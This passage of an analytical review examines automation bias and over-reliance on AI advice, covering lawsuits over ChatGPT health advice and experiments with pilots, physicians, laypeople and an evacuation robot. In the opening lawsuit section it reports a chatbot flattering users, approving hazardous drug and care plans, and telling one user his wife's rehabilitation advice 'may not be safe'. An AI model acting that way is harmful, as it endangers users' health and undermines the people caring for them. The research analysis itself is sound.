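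Winters was already staying in his recliner because standing made him dizzy when ChatGPT endorsed his doing so. He may also have wanted to avoid doctors after years of unhelpful appointments, as Jezebel assumes. But the complaint says he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was certain he did not need medical care, which suggests he might have gone to hospital if it had answered differently. Its reassurance did not stop him from calling an ambulance once his symptoms became severe.

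If the complaint is accurate, Nelson's case comes closest to a chatbot causing the harm. He was already taking drugs and wanted guidance on them, but the specific combination came from the chatbot. It is impossible to say whether a chatbot caused the bromide patient's harm. He appears to have decided on his own to cut out salt, and only the missing chat could show where the idea of eating bromide came from.

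In all three lawsuits, ChatGPT gave both cautious and permissive advice, and the users followed the permissive advice. Obedience alone cannot explain this, because an obedient user would have had to follow both. The users may have given more weight to the replies they wanted to hear, which would fit licensing. But the permissive replies were also more detailed and, for Wan and Winters, came day after day, so a user with no preference might have followed them too. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the excerpts the lawyers chose.

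Winters argues in his complaint that the design of GPT-4o was a "substantial factor" in his injury. Under California law, a substantial factor does not have to be the only cause, so a jury could hold OpenAI liable even if GPT-4o only approved a plan that the user brought to it.

### Long use and personal advice

Wan had used ChatGPT heavily since 2023, Winters for just over a year and Nelson since high school. Heavy users receive far more advice, so they would be over-represented among the injured even if long use made them no readier than anyone else to do what a chatbot says. At 1,500 messages a week, Wan would have sent 78,000 in a year. If one reply in 10,000 were hazardous, to use an invented rate, she would have received about eight hazardous replies.

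The advice was also personal, which may have made it harder for other people to correct. ChatGPT told Wan that adjusting her own pills suited patients like her, who were "highly cognitively sensitive". With Winters it used the language of his faith. The day after his embolism, he mentioned that his wife was going to make him attend a rehabilitation programme, and ChatGPT replied that her opinion "may not be safe for your unique situation". A user who accepts that their case is unique may think a nurse's general knowledge doesn't apply to it. Testing whether people follow personal advice more often than general advice requires controlled trials.

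Wan had a neurologist, Winters had a nurse at home, and Nelson had a mother who doubted the chatbot, so lack of access to better advice does not explain these cases. The volunteer who misconfigured a firewall in the laptop study, by contrast, had nobody to ask. Wan and Winters also had weeks to change course while their symptoms gave them reason to, much like the drivers who kept going as an outback road got worse.

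The lawsuits resemble each other partly because Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center represent both Winters and Nelson's parents, and presumably look for clients whose stories support the same legal arguments. In another, similar suit, David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington state, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, and that he ended up in hospital, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.

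A single well-recorded case is enough to prove that this kind of compliance happens. Wan's blood test is the best evidence in the group because it measured what she did, while most studies of medical advice have to rely on what people say they did. In the chats, the user brings up an idea, and the chatbot approves it, gives a detailed plan, and reassures the user whenever they waver. We can't tell from the chats how often people follow such advice, because nobody counts the users who got the same reassurance and saw a doctor anyway. OpenAI has the conversations but can't tell from them which pills those users took.

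## Automation bias experiments with pilots and clinicians

Many controlled experiments on automation bias test pilots or clinicians. These professionals learn to check one source of information against another, so they might catch more of a machine's mistakes than most people.

### The false engine fire

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested professional pilots in a flight simulator whose computer falsely reported an engine fire. The pilots flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. Their simulated flight went from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays like those of a Boeing 747-400, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). None of the other indicators that would normally confirm an engine fire did so, which gave pilots who checked them good reason to doubt the message.

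Pilots shut the engine down anyway, and later justified this by describing other indicators of fire that had never appeared. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory". She suspects that experience can work against pilots here, because someone who knows what an engine fire looks like may see the whole pattern after getting only one piece of it. The pilots may also have been defending their decision after the fact, and their later memories can't establish what they believed at the time. In either case, an investigator who relied on their accounts would have concluded that they had checked the other indicators.

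Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt responsible for how they used the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel responsible, so this is weak evidence that appealing to responsibility would help.

The exact counts come from Skitka's experiment with gauges and an imperfect automated aid, which was given to half of the 80 students. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong prompts, or 65%, although they knew that the gauges were always right. Of the 39 students in the analysis, nine followed all six and only one followed none. The aid also made students less watchful. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed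 0.18 of the same six.

Aviation Today wrote that the gap between the two groups should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. Skitka's full results are less alarming. When the aid correctly announced 88 events, students who had it responded correctly to an average of 83.0, compared with 71.9 for students without it. The aid therefore prevented about 11 errors per student and caused about six. That is a net benefit if all errors are equally serious, but the aid would do far more harm than good if one of the six shut down a healthy engine. Students with the aid followed 94% of its correct prompts and 65% of its wrong ones, a difference of 29 percentage points.

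Skitka then tested several remedies on another 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Neither having a second crew member nor adding the word "Verify" to each prompt reduced the number of wrong prompts that students obeyed. Students with ordinary instructions obeyed an average of 3.84 of six wrong prompts. Those told that they *must* verify every prompt obeyed 3.31, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The only remedy that clearly worked was a lesson about automation bias, which explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Students who had that lesson obeyed 2.59 wrong prompts, a third fewer than those with ordinary instructions. They were tested shortly after the lesson, so it might help less if a pilot had taken it a year earlier.

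### Automation bias as a matter of attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and attributed results like these more to limited attention than to the usual explanation, excessive trust in machines. A person with several things to do has to divide their attention, and naturally gives less of it to a task that a machine seems to be handling. This is often sensible, since checking a reliable machine nearly always confirms that it was right, but it means the person can miss the machine's rare errors.

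A person may never look at the contrary evidence, or may look at it without taking it in, like the drivers in Kennedy's simulator who failed to notice a clear "no left turn" sign. If pilots can look at normal engine readings without registering them, telling them to look will not be enough. Mosier adds that modern cockpit displays simplify what they show and often make it hard to find the figures a pilot would need for a proper check. Display design may therefore contribute to some failures to check.

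If this account is right, people will make more of these errors when they are busy, and practice will not solve the problem, because an expert's attention is limited too. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's results with pairs and with the "Verify" prompt fit this well. Her results with a lesson about automation bias fit less well, unless "prevent" means "eliminate", since students who had the lesson still obeyed 43% of the wrong prompts.

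The evidence on workload is mixed. In a 2007 study that Mosier describes, pilots diagnosing a problem under time pressure searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. But researchers have also found automation bias in people with only one task. The difficulty of checking the machine's answer may matter as much as a lack of time.

### Three recent experiments with physicians

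Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. Testing a sample with too few tumour cells may miss a mutation and lead to the wrong treatment.

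In 38 of the 560 assessments made with the AI, or about 7%, a participant who had been right two weeks earlier gave an estimate on the wrong side of the cutoff, as the AI had. The AI's advice turned a wrong answer into a right one only 29 times, although the estimates moved closer to the truth on average. Some of the 38 errors may have had nothing to do with the AI, because estimating tumour cells by eye is imprecise. A pathologist who says 23% one week could easily say 27% two weeks later. The experiment had no control group that made both estimates without help, which would have shown how often this happens.

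Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown, which allows a test of the attention account. Wrong advice overturned a right judgment equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 cases each. Participants relied on the AI slightly more under time pressure, averaging 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it). Rosbach and colleagues argue that time pressure also made the bias more severe, because the overturned estimates were off by 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it. That difference could be due to chance, since each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely.

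*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases twice, once with an AI's prediction and once without, in random order and at least four weeks apart. Accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it. The researchers defined "strict erroneous-AI adoption harm" as a case in which a pathologist was right without the AI but gave its wrong diagnosis when using it. This happened in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%, which makes it seem as though automation bias had almost disappeared.

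But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations. In 93 of the 120 (78%), the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one. Of those 93 matches, 81 did not count as harm because the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI.

The third experiment, from August 2026, concerns skin disease. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

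In 48 cases, a physician had the right answer before CORA offered a wrong one. The physicians abandoned their right answer in 17 of these cases (35%). CORA's citations seem to have played a large part. Physicians gave up their right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that at least one cited passage supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. However, Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random, and physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, so those who were already wavering may have been more inclined to find a passage convincing.

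Other ways of justifying advice have similar problems. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not solve this. Citations and explanations are meant to help people check advice, but they can also lead people to think they no longer need to check it.

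Physicians in the skin study changed 23 right answers to wrong ones in total. Besides the 17 above, they changed six when CORA had also been right, which is about 1% of the 473 occasions when both were right. Wrong advice cannot explain those six changes, so the 1% serves as a baseline. Nearly all of the 35% therefore seems to be due to the wrong advice.

### Putting the rates on one basis

The headline figures of 7%, 0.2% and 35% for how easily a machine can mislead a physician can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. The first two are percentages of all cases in the experiment, including the many in which the machine was right and could not have misled anyone. The 35% is a percentage of only the cases in which the physician was right and the machine was wrong.

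Two of the experiments provide enough detail for a conversion. CORA was wrong 48 times when the physician was right. Physicians were initially wrong 215 times, and CORA was right in 171 of those cases and wrong in the other 44. CORA was therefore wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In the lung trial, the AI erred in 120 observations. Without the AI, the pathologists were wrong in at least 81 of these, so they were right in at most 39.

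| | Right judgments overturned by wrong advice | Share of all cases | Share of cases with wrong advice | Share of cases where the advice was wrong and the unaided judgment right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung trial (Guo, Zhang and colleagues) | 12 | 0.2% of 5,264 | 10% of 120 | at least 31% (12 of at most 39) |
| Skin study (Chanda and colleagues) | 17 | 2.3% of 736 | 18% of 92 | 35% of 48 |
| Tumour-cell study (Rosbach and colleagues) | 38 | 6.8% of 560 | unknown | unknown |

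Overturned judgments made up about 2.3% of all cases in the skin study and about 0.2% in the lung trial, a tenfold difference. This share is the product of three rates: how often the AI was wrong, how often the physician would have been right in those cases, and how often the physician then gave way. The calculation is 12.5% × 52% × 35% for the skin study and 2.3% × 33% × 31% for the lung trial. CORA was wrong more than five times as often as the lung AI, which accounts for most of the difference. Physicians gave way at similar rates in both studies, as the last column shows.

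In the tumour-cell study, the share of correct judgments that participants abandoned after wrong AI advice depends on how many of the 20 images the AI put on the wrong side of 25%. Each such image created at most 28 opportunities to abandon a correct judgment, one per participant. If, hypothetically, the AI misjudged four images, there were at most 112 opportunities, and participants abandoned a correct judgment in at least 34% of them. If it misjudged eight, the minimum would be 17%. Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% falls within the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical specialties, and they take this as a sign that automation bias is fairly stable. But a rate calculated over all cases depends on how often the machine errs, so the agreement may be a coincidence. The 65% among Skitka's students, for example, becomes 4% when calculated over all 100 events.

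The last column is the best guide to how people respond to bad advice, but both of its figures are based on few cases. The 95% confidence interval for the skin study runs from about 22% to 49%. All eight lung pathologists read the same 658 cases, so the 120 wrong predictions probably come from only 15 cases, each read eight times, and a different 15 could have given a different result.

Physicians in both experiments were better than chance at telling good advice from bad. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to the right answer 64% of the time, compared with about 35% for giving in to wrong advice. In the lung trial, physicians switched to the right answer on good advice roughly 60% of the time. Chanda and colleagues reasonably conclude that their physicians were not deferring blindly. Still, physicians who give up a right answer a third of the time are a weak safeguard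 against bad advice.

A more accurate system would mislead people in a smaller share of cases, even if its users became no better at catching its errors. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model well behind the best current ones, and halving its error rate would roughly halve the 2.3%. The 35% might not change, or might even rise if physicians stopped checking a system that had been right for months.

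### Whether expertise protects

Experts might do better with a faulty machine because they are more often right to begin with, or because they are harder to sway. The experiments provide some evidence that they are harder to sway. Rosbach and colleagues sorted participants into four levels of experience and found that reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 with each step up. The most experienced would therefore score about 0.18 lower than the least experienced, where the average score was about 0.5. But only two participants had less than five years' experience. More importantly, the measure counts any movement towards the AI's estimate, whether or not the estimate was good, so an expert who ignored all advice would appear to be good at resisting bad advice.

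The lung trial has the same problem, because its AI was right almost 98% of the time. Using the AI raised junior pathologists' accuracy by 12.5 points and senior pathologists' by 4.4, but these gains mostly show who benefited from good advice. Seniors had fewer errors to correct, so their smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean they were less suggestible.

Other results suggest that expertise offers limited protection. The pilots who remembered phantom indicators were professionals. In the skin study, 20 of the 46 physicians had at least ten years' experience after their residency, and the group still abandoned a third of its correct answers when CORA was wrong. Knowing about AI does not seem to be enough either. Chanda and colleagues cite a trial in which flawed chatbot suggestions made physicians less accurate despite their AI-literacy training.

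Being right to begin with is a more reliable advantage, but physicians are less often right in the cases where the AI is wrong. Without help, the lung pathologists were wrong in about 17% of all observations, but in at least 68% of those where the AI was wrong. The pattern was milder with CORA. Physicians' first answers were right 73% of the time when CORA was right and 52% of the time when it was wrong. Some cases are probably hard for everyone, whether because the tissue is ambiguous or the question is badly worded. A hospital that counts on its physicians to catch the AI's errors should not assume that they will be as accurate on cases the AI gets wrong as on the rest.

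Feeling confident doesn't help much either. In the tumour-cell study, participants who were confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, but those who felt confident while using it relied on it more. Average confidence rose in both that study and the lung trial when the AI was available. A physician's confidence after seeing the AI's advice is therefore weak evidence that they have checked it.

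Senior and junior pathologists both have their own diagnosis to defend, but laypeople may not. Other researchers have compared laypeople with physicians directly.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Skitka's students followed 65% of wrong prompts, while the physicians in the skin study switched to the wrong answer in 35% of cases where they had first answered correctly and the advice contradicted them. One possible reason is that the physicians had to record an answer before seeing the advice. This gave them something to compare it with, and people may also dislike changing an answer they have just recorded. The students didn't answer first, because they received the aid's prompts as each event happened.

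This probably explains some of the difference, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to tell how much. The students had about ten seconds to respond to a gauge while also steering with a joystick, whereas the physicians had a single question to answer and no countdown. The lung trial is a closer comparison, since the pathologists made their unaided diagnoses at least four weeks before or after the aided ones. If committing to an answer just beforehand were a strong defence, the lung pathologists should have given way much more often than the physicians in the skin study. Their rate was at least 31%, close to the skin study's 35%, but it could be much higher.

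Bokov and colleagues describe a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which some physicians got the AI's opinion first and others got it as a second opinion. Both groups made better diagnoses than physicians using conventional resources. This is reassuring about ordinary use, where most of the advice is right, but an average over all cases is little guide to the few where the AI is wrong. A direct test would show physicians the same planted errors either before or after they had formed their own view, and compare how many final diagnoses were wrong. Researchers could then count the harm without needing anyone's first answer.

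Experiments that do record a first judgment tend to overlook the harm a machine can do by agreeing with a mistake. They measure harm by counting correct judgments that were overturned, so they leave out cases where the physician and the machine make the same mistake. The lung trial had at least 81 of these cases, compared with 12 correct diagnoses that were overturned. Many of the 81 would have been wrong anyway. In a real hospital, though, an uncertain pathologist might order another test or ask a colleague, and a machine that agrees with them removes a reason to do so. ChatGPT may have done damage in the same way by approving plans its users already had in mind.

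## Experiments on health advice given to the public

Physicians gave up about a third of their right answers when an AI contradicted them. In some experiments, laypeople, who have little training to check an answer against, accept wrong advice almost as readily as right advice. In others, they fail to use advice that would have helped them.

### Voice assistants in 2018

In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (2018), Bickmore and colleagues had 54 adults ask Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant about medical problems. These assistants were far more primitive than current chatbots, so their error rates are out of date, but the participants' behaviour is still informative. Each participant read a short scenario, such as having a headache while taking a blood thinner. The researchers then took the scenario away, leaving only a card with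 the medical terms, and gave the participant five minutes to question the assistant in their own words. Afterwards, the participant said what they would do.

Participants attempted 394 tasks. They named an action in 168 and gave up or ran out of time on the other 226. Of the 168 actions, 49 (29%) could have caused harm, including 27 (16%) that could have caused death. An internist and a pharmacist separately rated each action on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 4 (death), then settled their disagreements by discussion. They assumed the worst case, including the possibility that the person would repeat the action over time, so a rating of 4 means only that the action could conceivably kill someone.

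The 29% does not measure how often people follow hazardous instructions, because the researchers did not count the wrong answers that participants rejected. Many of the harmful actions did not come from an instruction. The researchers traced the causes of 44 cases and classified only 12 as cases where the assistant gave wrong or misleading information. Even those 12 seem to include a participant who asked Siri how many drinks they could have while taking the opioid OxyContin. Siri misheard and set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that they could drink until then.

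Most often, in nine cases, the participant left out part of the scenario and the assistant correctly answered the incomplete question. Participants also dropped details when an assistant failed to understand them. One participant told Siri about a man who had clutched his chest and fallen. Siri garbled the sentence, so the participant asked only what to do if someone falls, read some web pages about falls, and planned to talk to the man and keep him still.

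Participants reported harmful actions in 27 of 129 tasks with Siri, 20 of 129 with Google Assistant and 2 of 136 with Alexa. Alexa's users had few actions to report because they failed to complete 92% of their tasks. Among completed tasks, harmful actions were more common with Google Assistant (20 of 57, or 35%) than with Siri (27 of 100, or 27%). The experiment had no control group, so it can't show how many people would have chosen a harmful action after an ordinary web search.

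### Accurate and inaccurate answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) gave people finished answers to read, which avoided the difficulty people had in 2018 with getting answers from voice assistants. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. They used a version released before ChatGPT, so its accuracy is not evidence of how accurate current models are. Four physicians assessed GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 44% of the answers as low in accuracy.

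Of the 300 people who took part in three experiments, only 96 rated how willing they would be to follow the advice. Each imagined being the patient and read ten questions with answers, without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average willingness to follow the advice was 4.00 for accurate AI answers, 3.85 for inaccurate AI answers and 3.68 for doctors' answers. These differences could be due to chance. Participants also judged 87% of the inaccurate AI answers to be valid, compared with 95% of the accurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers.

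According to MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, a summary of the published version, participants showed a "high tendency to follow the potentially harmful medical advice". That claim is too strong, because the experiment measured only what participants said they would do about somebody else's medical problem. An answer also counted as low in accuracy if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so some of these answers may have been vague or incomplete rather than dangerous. The ratings do suggest that laypeople can barely tell which answers a doctor would doubt.

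In another experiment, the researchers told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with an AI's help. The label made little difference, except that participants trusted accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. Participants seem to have responded mainly to the text, which is some evidence against the idea that people defer to an answer because it comes from an AI.

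### Right advice that people do not use

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain had to explain symptoms and choose between several suggestions, which people who read a finished answer don't have to do. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups of participants discussed their scenarios with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. All participants then chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. Each of the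 four groups produced 600 answers.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often and named relevant conditions more often. The researchers collected these data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now out of date, but the gap between how the models did alone and how people did with them also reflects how people use the models.

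The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 91% to 99% of cases when given the full scenario, which suggests that participants had not told them enough. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, at most about half of participants included one in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were only slightly better at choosing than someone picking from the models' suggestions at random.

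Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. One recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Some users corrected the model after it misread their symptoms. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of a large collection of real health conversations with chatbots, describes users leaving out details too, so role-playing is not the only reason people do this.

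A missing detail can also produce a hazardous instruction. Two participants given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A safety test that always supplies this detail would miss replies like the second, and so would understate how often the system gives real users hazardous instructions. Having another AI play the patient doesn't solve this, because in the researchers' simulation such patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did.

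Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was. Staying at home with a serious illness can be as dangerous as following a hazardous instruction. The control group also underestimated the urgency, so the chatbots probably did not cause the mistake, but they mostly failed to correct it.

Poor communication explains only part of this. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested advice without a conversation between participants and the AI. In March 2024, the researchers gave 600 people in Germany a real patient's description of their symptoms and asked whether the case needed emergency care, a doctor or only self-care. Participants then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's advice but barely changed with ChatGPT's (54.8% to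 54.2%), although ChatGPT had received the whole description.

Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases in an earlier test, so a group that always adopted its answer would have been right about 70% of the time. Participants achieved roughly two-thirds of the improvement that always following Ada would have produced. It is less clear why ChatGPT's advice had no effect. It may not have been much better than the participants' own judgment. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a systematic review, reports accuracy on such decisions of 47% to 62% for laypeople and 58% to 76% for language models. The replies may also have been too general to change anyone's mind. In interviews about the two systems, some participants complained of generic answers, and some felt overwhelmed by the amount of information.

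### Laypeople and physicians compared

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how laypeople respond when an AI gives them a clear answer, and whether giving reasons for the answer makes a difference. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The researchers asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Participants judged every photograph both with and without an AI's prediction. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two for each participant. The researchers randomly varied what else appeared with the prediction.

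| Shown with the AI's prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI's confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map of the parts of the image that mattered most | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation by a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

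*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department at Columbia University (DBMI), gives the figures in the last row as "about 13%" and "about 21%". These are percentage-point differences from people's accuracy without the AI. For example, a fall of 21 points would take a group from 70% right to 49% right.

These figures also include the effect of the prediction itself. Without an explanation, a prediction raised accuracy by 8.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when it was wrong. Adding a written explanation increased the gain by about 5 points and the loss by about 6.5. Most of the effect therefore came from the prediction, though the explanations clearly made it more persuasive. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, and the language model, GPT-4V, supported this by saying that the two halves of the mole did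 not match. That is a real warning sign of melanoma, and a layperson has no obvious way to tell when it is misleading.

Written explanations still helped on average. With ten right predictions and two wrong ones, the average gain was (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12, or about 7.7 points. If the effects stayed the same, the AI's explained predictions would do more harm than good only if more than about 39% of them were wrong. However, this calculation counts a missed cancer as no worse than a needless worry, and most of the improvement across the experiment came from recognising harmless moles.

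Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, notes in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the AI's mistakes hurt performance more than its right answers helped. This may be because laypeople had more right answers to lose than mistakes to correct, rather than because they found wrong advice more convincing. Without the AI they were right about 70% of the time, so they could gain at most 30 points. If their unaided accuracy was the same on the photographs that the AI got right and those it got wrong, right advice would have corrected about 44% of their mistakes, and wrong advice would have overturned about 30% of their right answers. If they were right unaided only half the time on the photographs that the AI got wrong, which is plausible because those may be harder, the figures become about 51% and 42%. The rough estimates for wrong advice, 30% and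 42%, are not far from the 35% of right answers that physicians gave up in the skin study by Chanda and colleagues.

Xu and colleagues reach a different conclusion about physicians. They showed 153 primary care physicians photographs of various skin diseases and asked for up to three possible diagnoses. Wrong AI predictions barely affected the physicians' accuracy, and the researchers describe expertise as a "cognitive firewall". But without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen by 21 points. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have changed the measured accuracy, even though a firewall should prevent this.

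The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks are not comparable, and they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. More of the students were "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the AI was right. However, each person saw only two or three cases in which the AI was wrong, and a student who knew too little to solve those would count as deferential even if they had ignored the AI. Expertise probably helps, since physicians can compare an explanation with what they already know. But the study by Chanda and colleagues, in which physicians often gave way to the AI, is a better test of whether expertise helps, because those physicians had far more right answers that they could abandon.

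The citations that seem to have misled those physicians also made correct advice more persuasive, as written explanations did. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice in 77% of cases when a cited passage appeared to support it, compared with 34% when they saw no support.

Xu and colleagues also varied whether people saw the AI's prediction before or after making their own judgment. Seeing it first raised the share of deferential laypeople by an average of 8.4 points, though this could be due to chance. The rise was 19 points among physicians who saw written explanations, but with 153 physicians in eight groups, that is a difference of three or four people. Overall final accuracy was about the same in either order. Asking people to judge first is sensible, but this experiment only weakly supports it.

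### Why the results differ

People in all these experiments had trouble telling right advice from wrong. They were almost as willing to follow GPT-3's inaccurate answers as its accurate ones, and they chose among the chatbots' suggested diagnoses little better than at random. The overall share of advice they took varied much more. People who have trouble judging advice will follow wrong advice if they take most of what they get, and miss right advice if they take little of it.

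In an experiment outside medicine, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss some of them with an AI that argued for a particular answer. Without feedback, an AI with a record of always being wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one with a record of always being right persuaded them 38% of the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time and the one that was always right 67%. So people can learn which adviser to believe, but only if they find out whether its advice was right. Patients often don't find out. For example, someone who stays at home with chest pain and feels better the next day may never learn whether the advice to stay at home was sound.

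How much advice people take seems to depend largely on its form. Xu and colleagues' participants saw one definite prediction, sometimes with reasons, while Bean and colleagues' participants had to extract the advice themselves and often got several possible diagnoses, with no strong argument for any of them. Jones and colleagues found that AI is far more persuasive when it argues its case in conversation than when it only states the answer. The form of the advice may also explain why Ada's changed more decisions than ChatGPT's, though Ada may simply have been right more often.

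The apparent source of advice can also affect whether people trust it, although Shekar and colleagues' labels had little effect. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes a test in which community health workers received advice from several versions of a chatbot. In straightforward cases, they trusted 90% of the wrong advice from a version presented as a friend. With a version that invoked the health department, they followed only 9.1% of the wrong advice while trusting 90.5% of the right advice. The estimates are imprecise, and the workers had some training, so the results should not be assumed to hold for the general public. Still, the second result is a useful exception because it suggests that people who know a subject can sometimes reject bad advice without also rejecting good advice.

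People who are poor at telling good advice from bad could compensate by checking what they are told, but access to an AI may discourage this. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answering medical questions checked facts significantly less, and did worse, when they had access to an AI.

This creates a problem for developers who want to fix the failure that Bean and colleagues found. A chatbot that asks about missing symptoms and then makes one clear recommendation would probably get more correct advice across to users, and the questions should also make its advice more accurate. But a clearer, more persuasive recommendation will mislead more people when it is wrong, so this change is safest in a system that is very rarely wrong about anything serious.

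The lawsuits over ChatGPT resemble the experiments with persuasive advice more than those with confusing advice. Wan and Winters got definite reassurance from a chatbot they had used for months, and they had little reliable feedback on whether it was right. No experiment here reproduces that combination. The participants were not ill, most encountered the advice only once and briefly, and nothing happened to them if they chose badly. Nearly all the wrong medical advice they received was plausible to someone without training, so their failure to reject it is weak evidence of what people do when a machine's mistake is obvious.

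## Experiments in which the machine's error was plain to see

Anyone can see that a dark room full of furniture is a poor escape from a fire, and most people know that a three-letter password is weak. If people reliably rejected instructions with such obvious errors, developers could concentrate on subtle mistakes that a layperson cannot easily detect, such as misreading a photograph of a mole.

In experiments with robots and chatbots, seeing the machine fail minutes earlier did surprisingly little to stop people from following its instructions. People did better when the instruction itself contradicted something they could see, such as an exit sign, or something they already knew, but a good number still followed it.

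### A robot in a smoke-filled hallway

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot's directions during what looked like a fire. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. The volunteers, mostly college students, did not know the purpose of the research. Each followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, to a conference room, where they filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. It performed well on the way there for half of the 26 people in the main experiment, but for the rest it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one.

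The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot in the smoke, lit up in red and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They had come in by a different doorway, which had exit signs.

All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it get lost. With a sample this small, the true rate could be as low as about 87%. Ubergizmo (2016) reports that the experiment began with 30 people, but the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons and another two stayed in the conference room. Counting the two who stayed as refusals would make the rate 26 of 28, or 93%, though they may never have seen where the robot was pointing.

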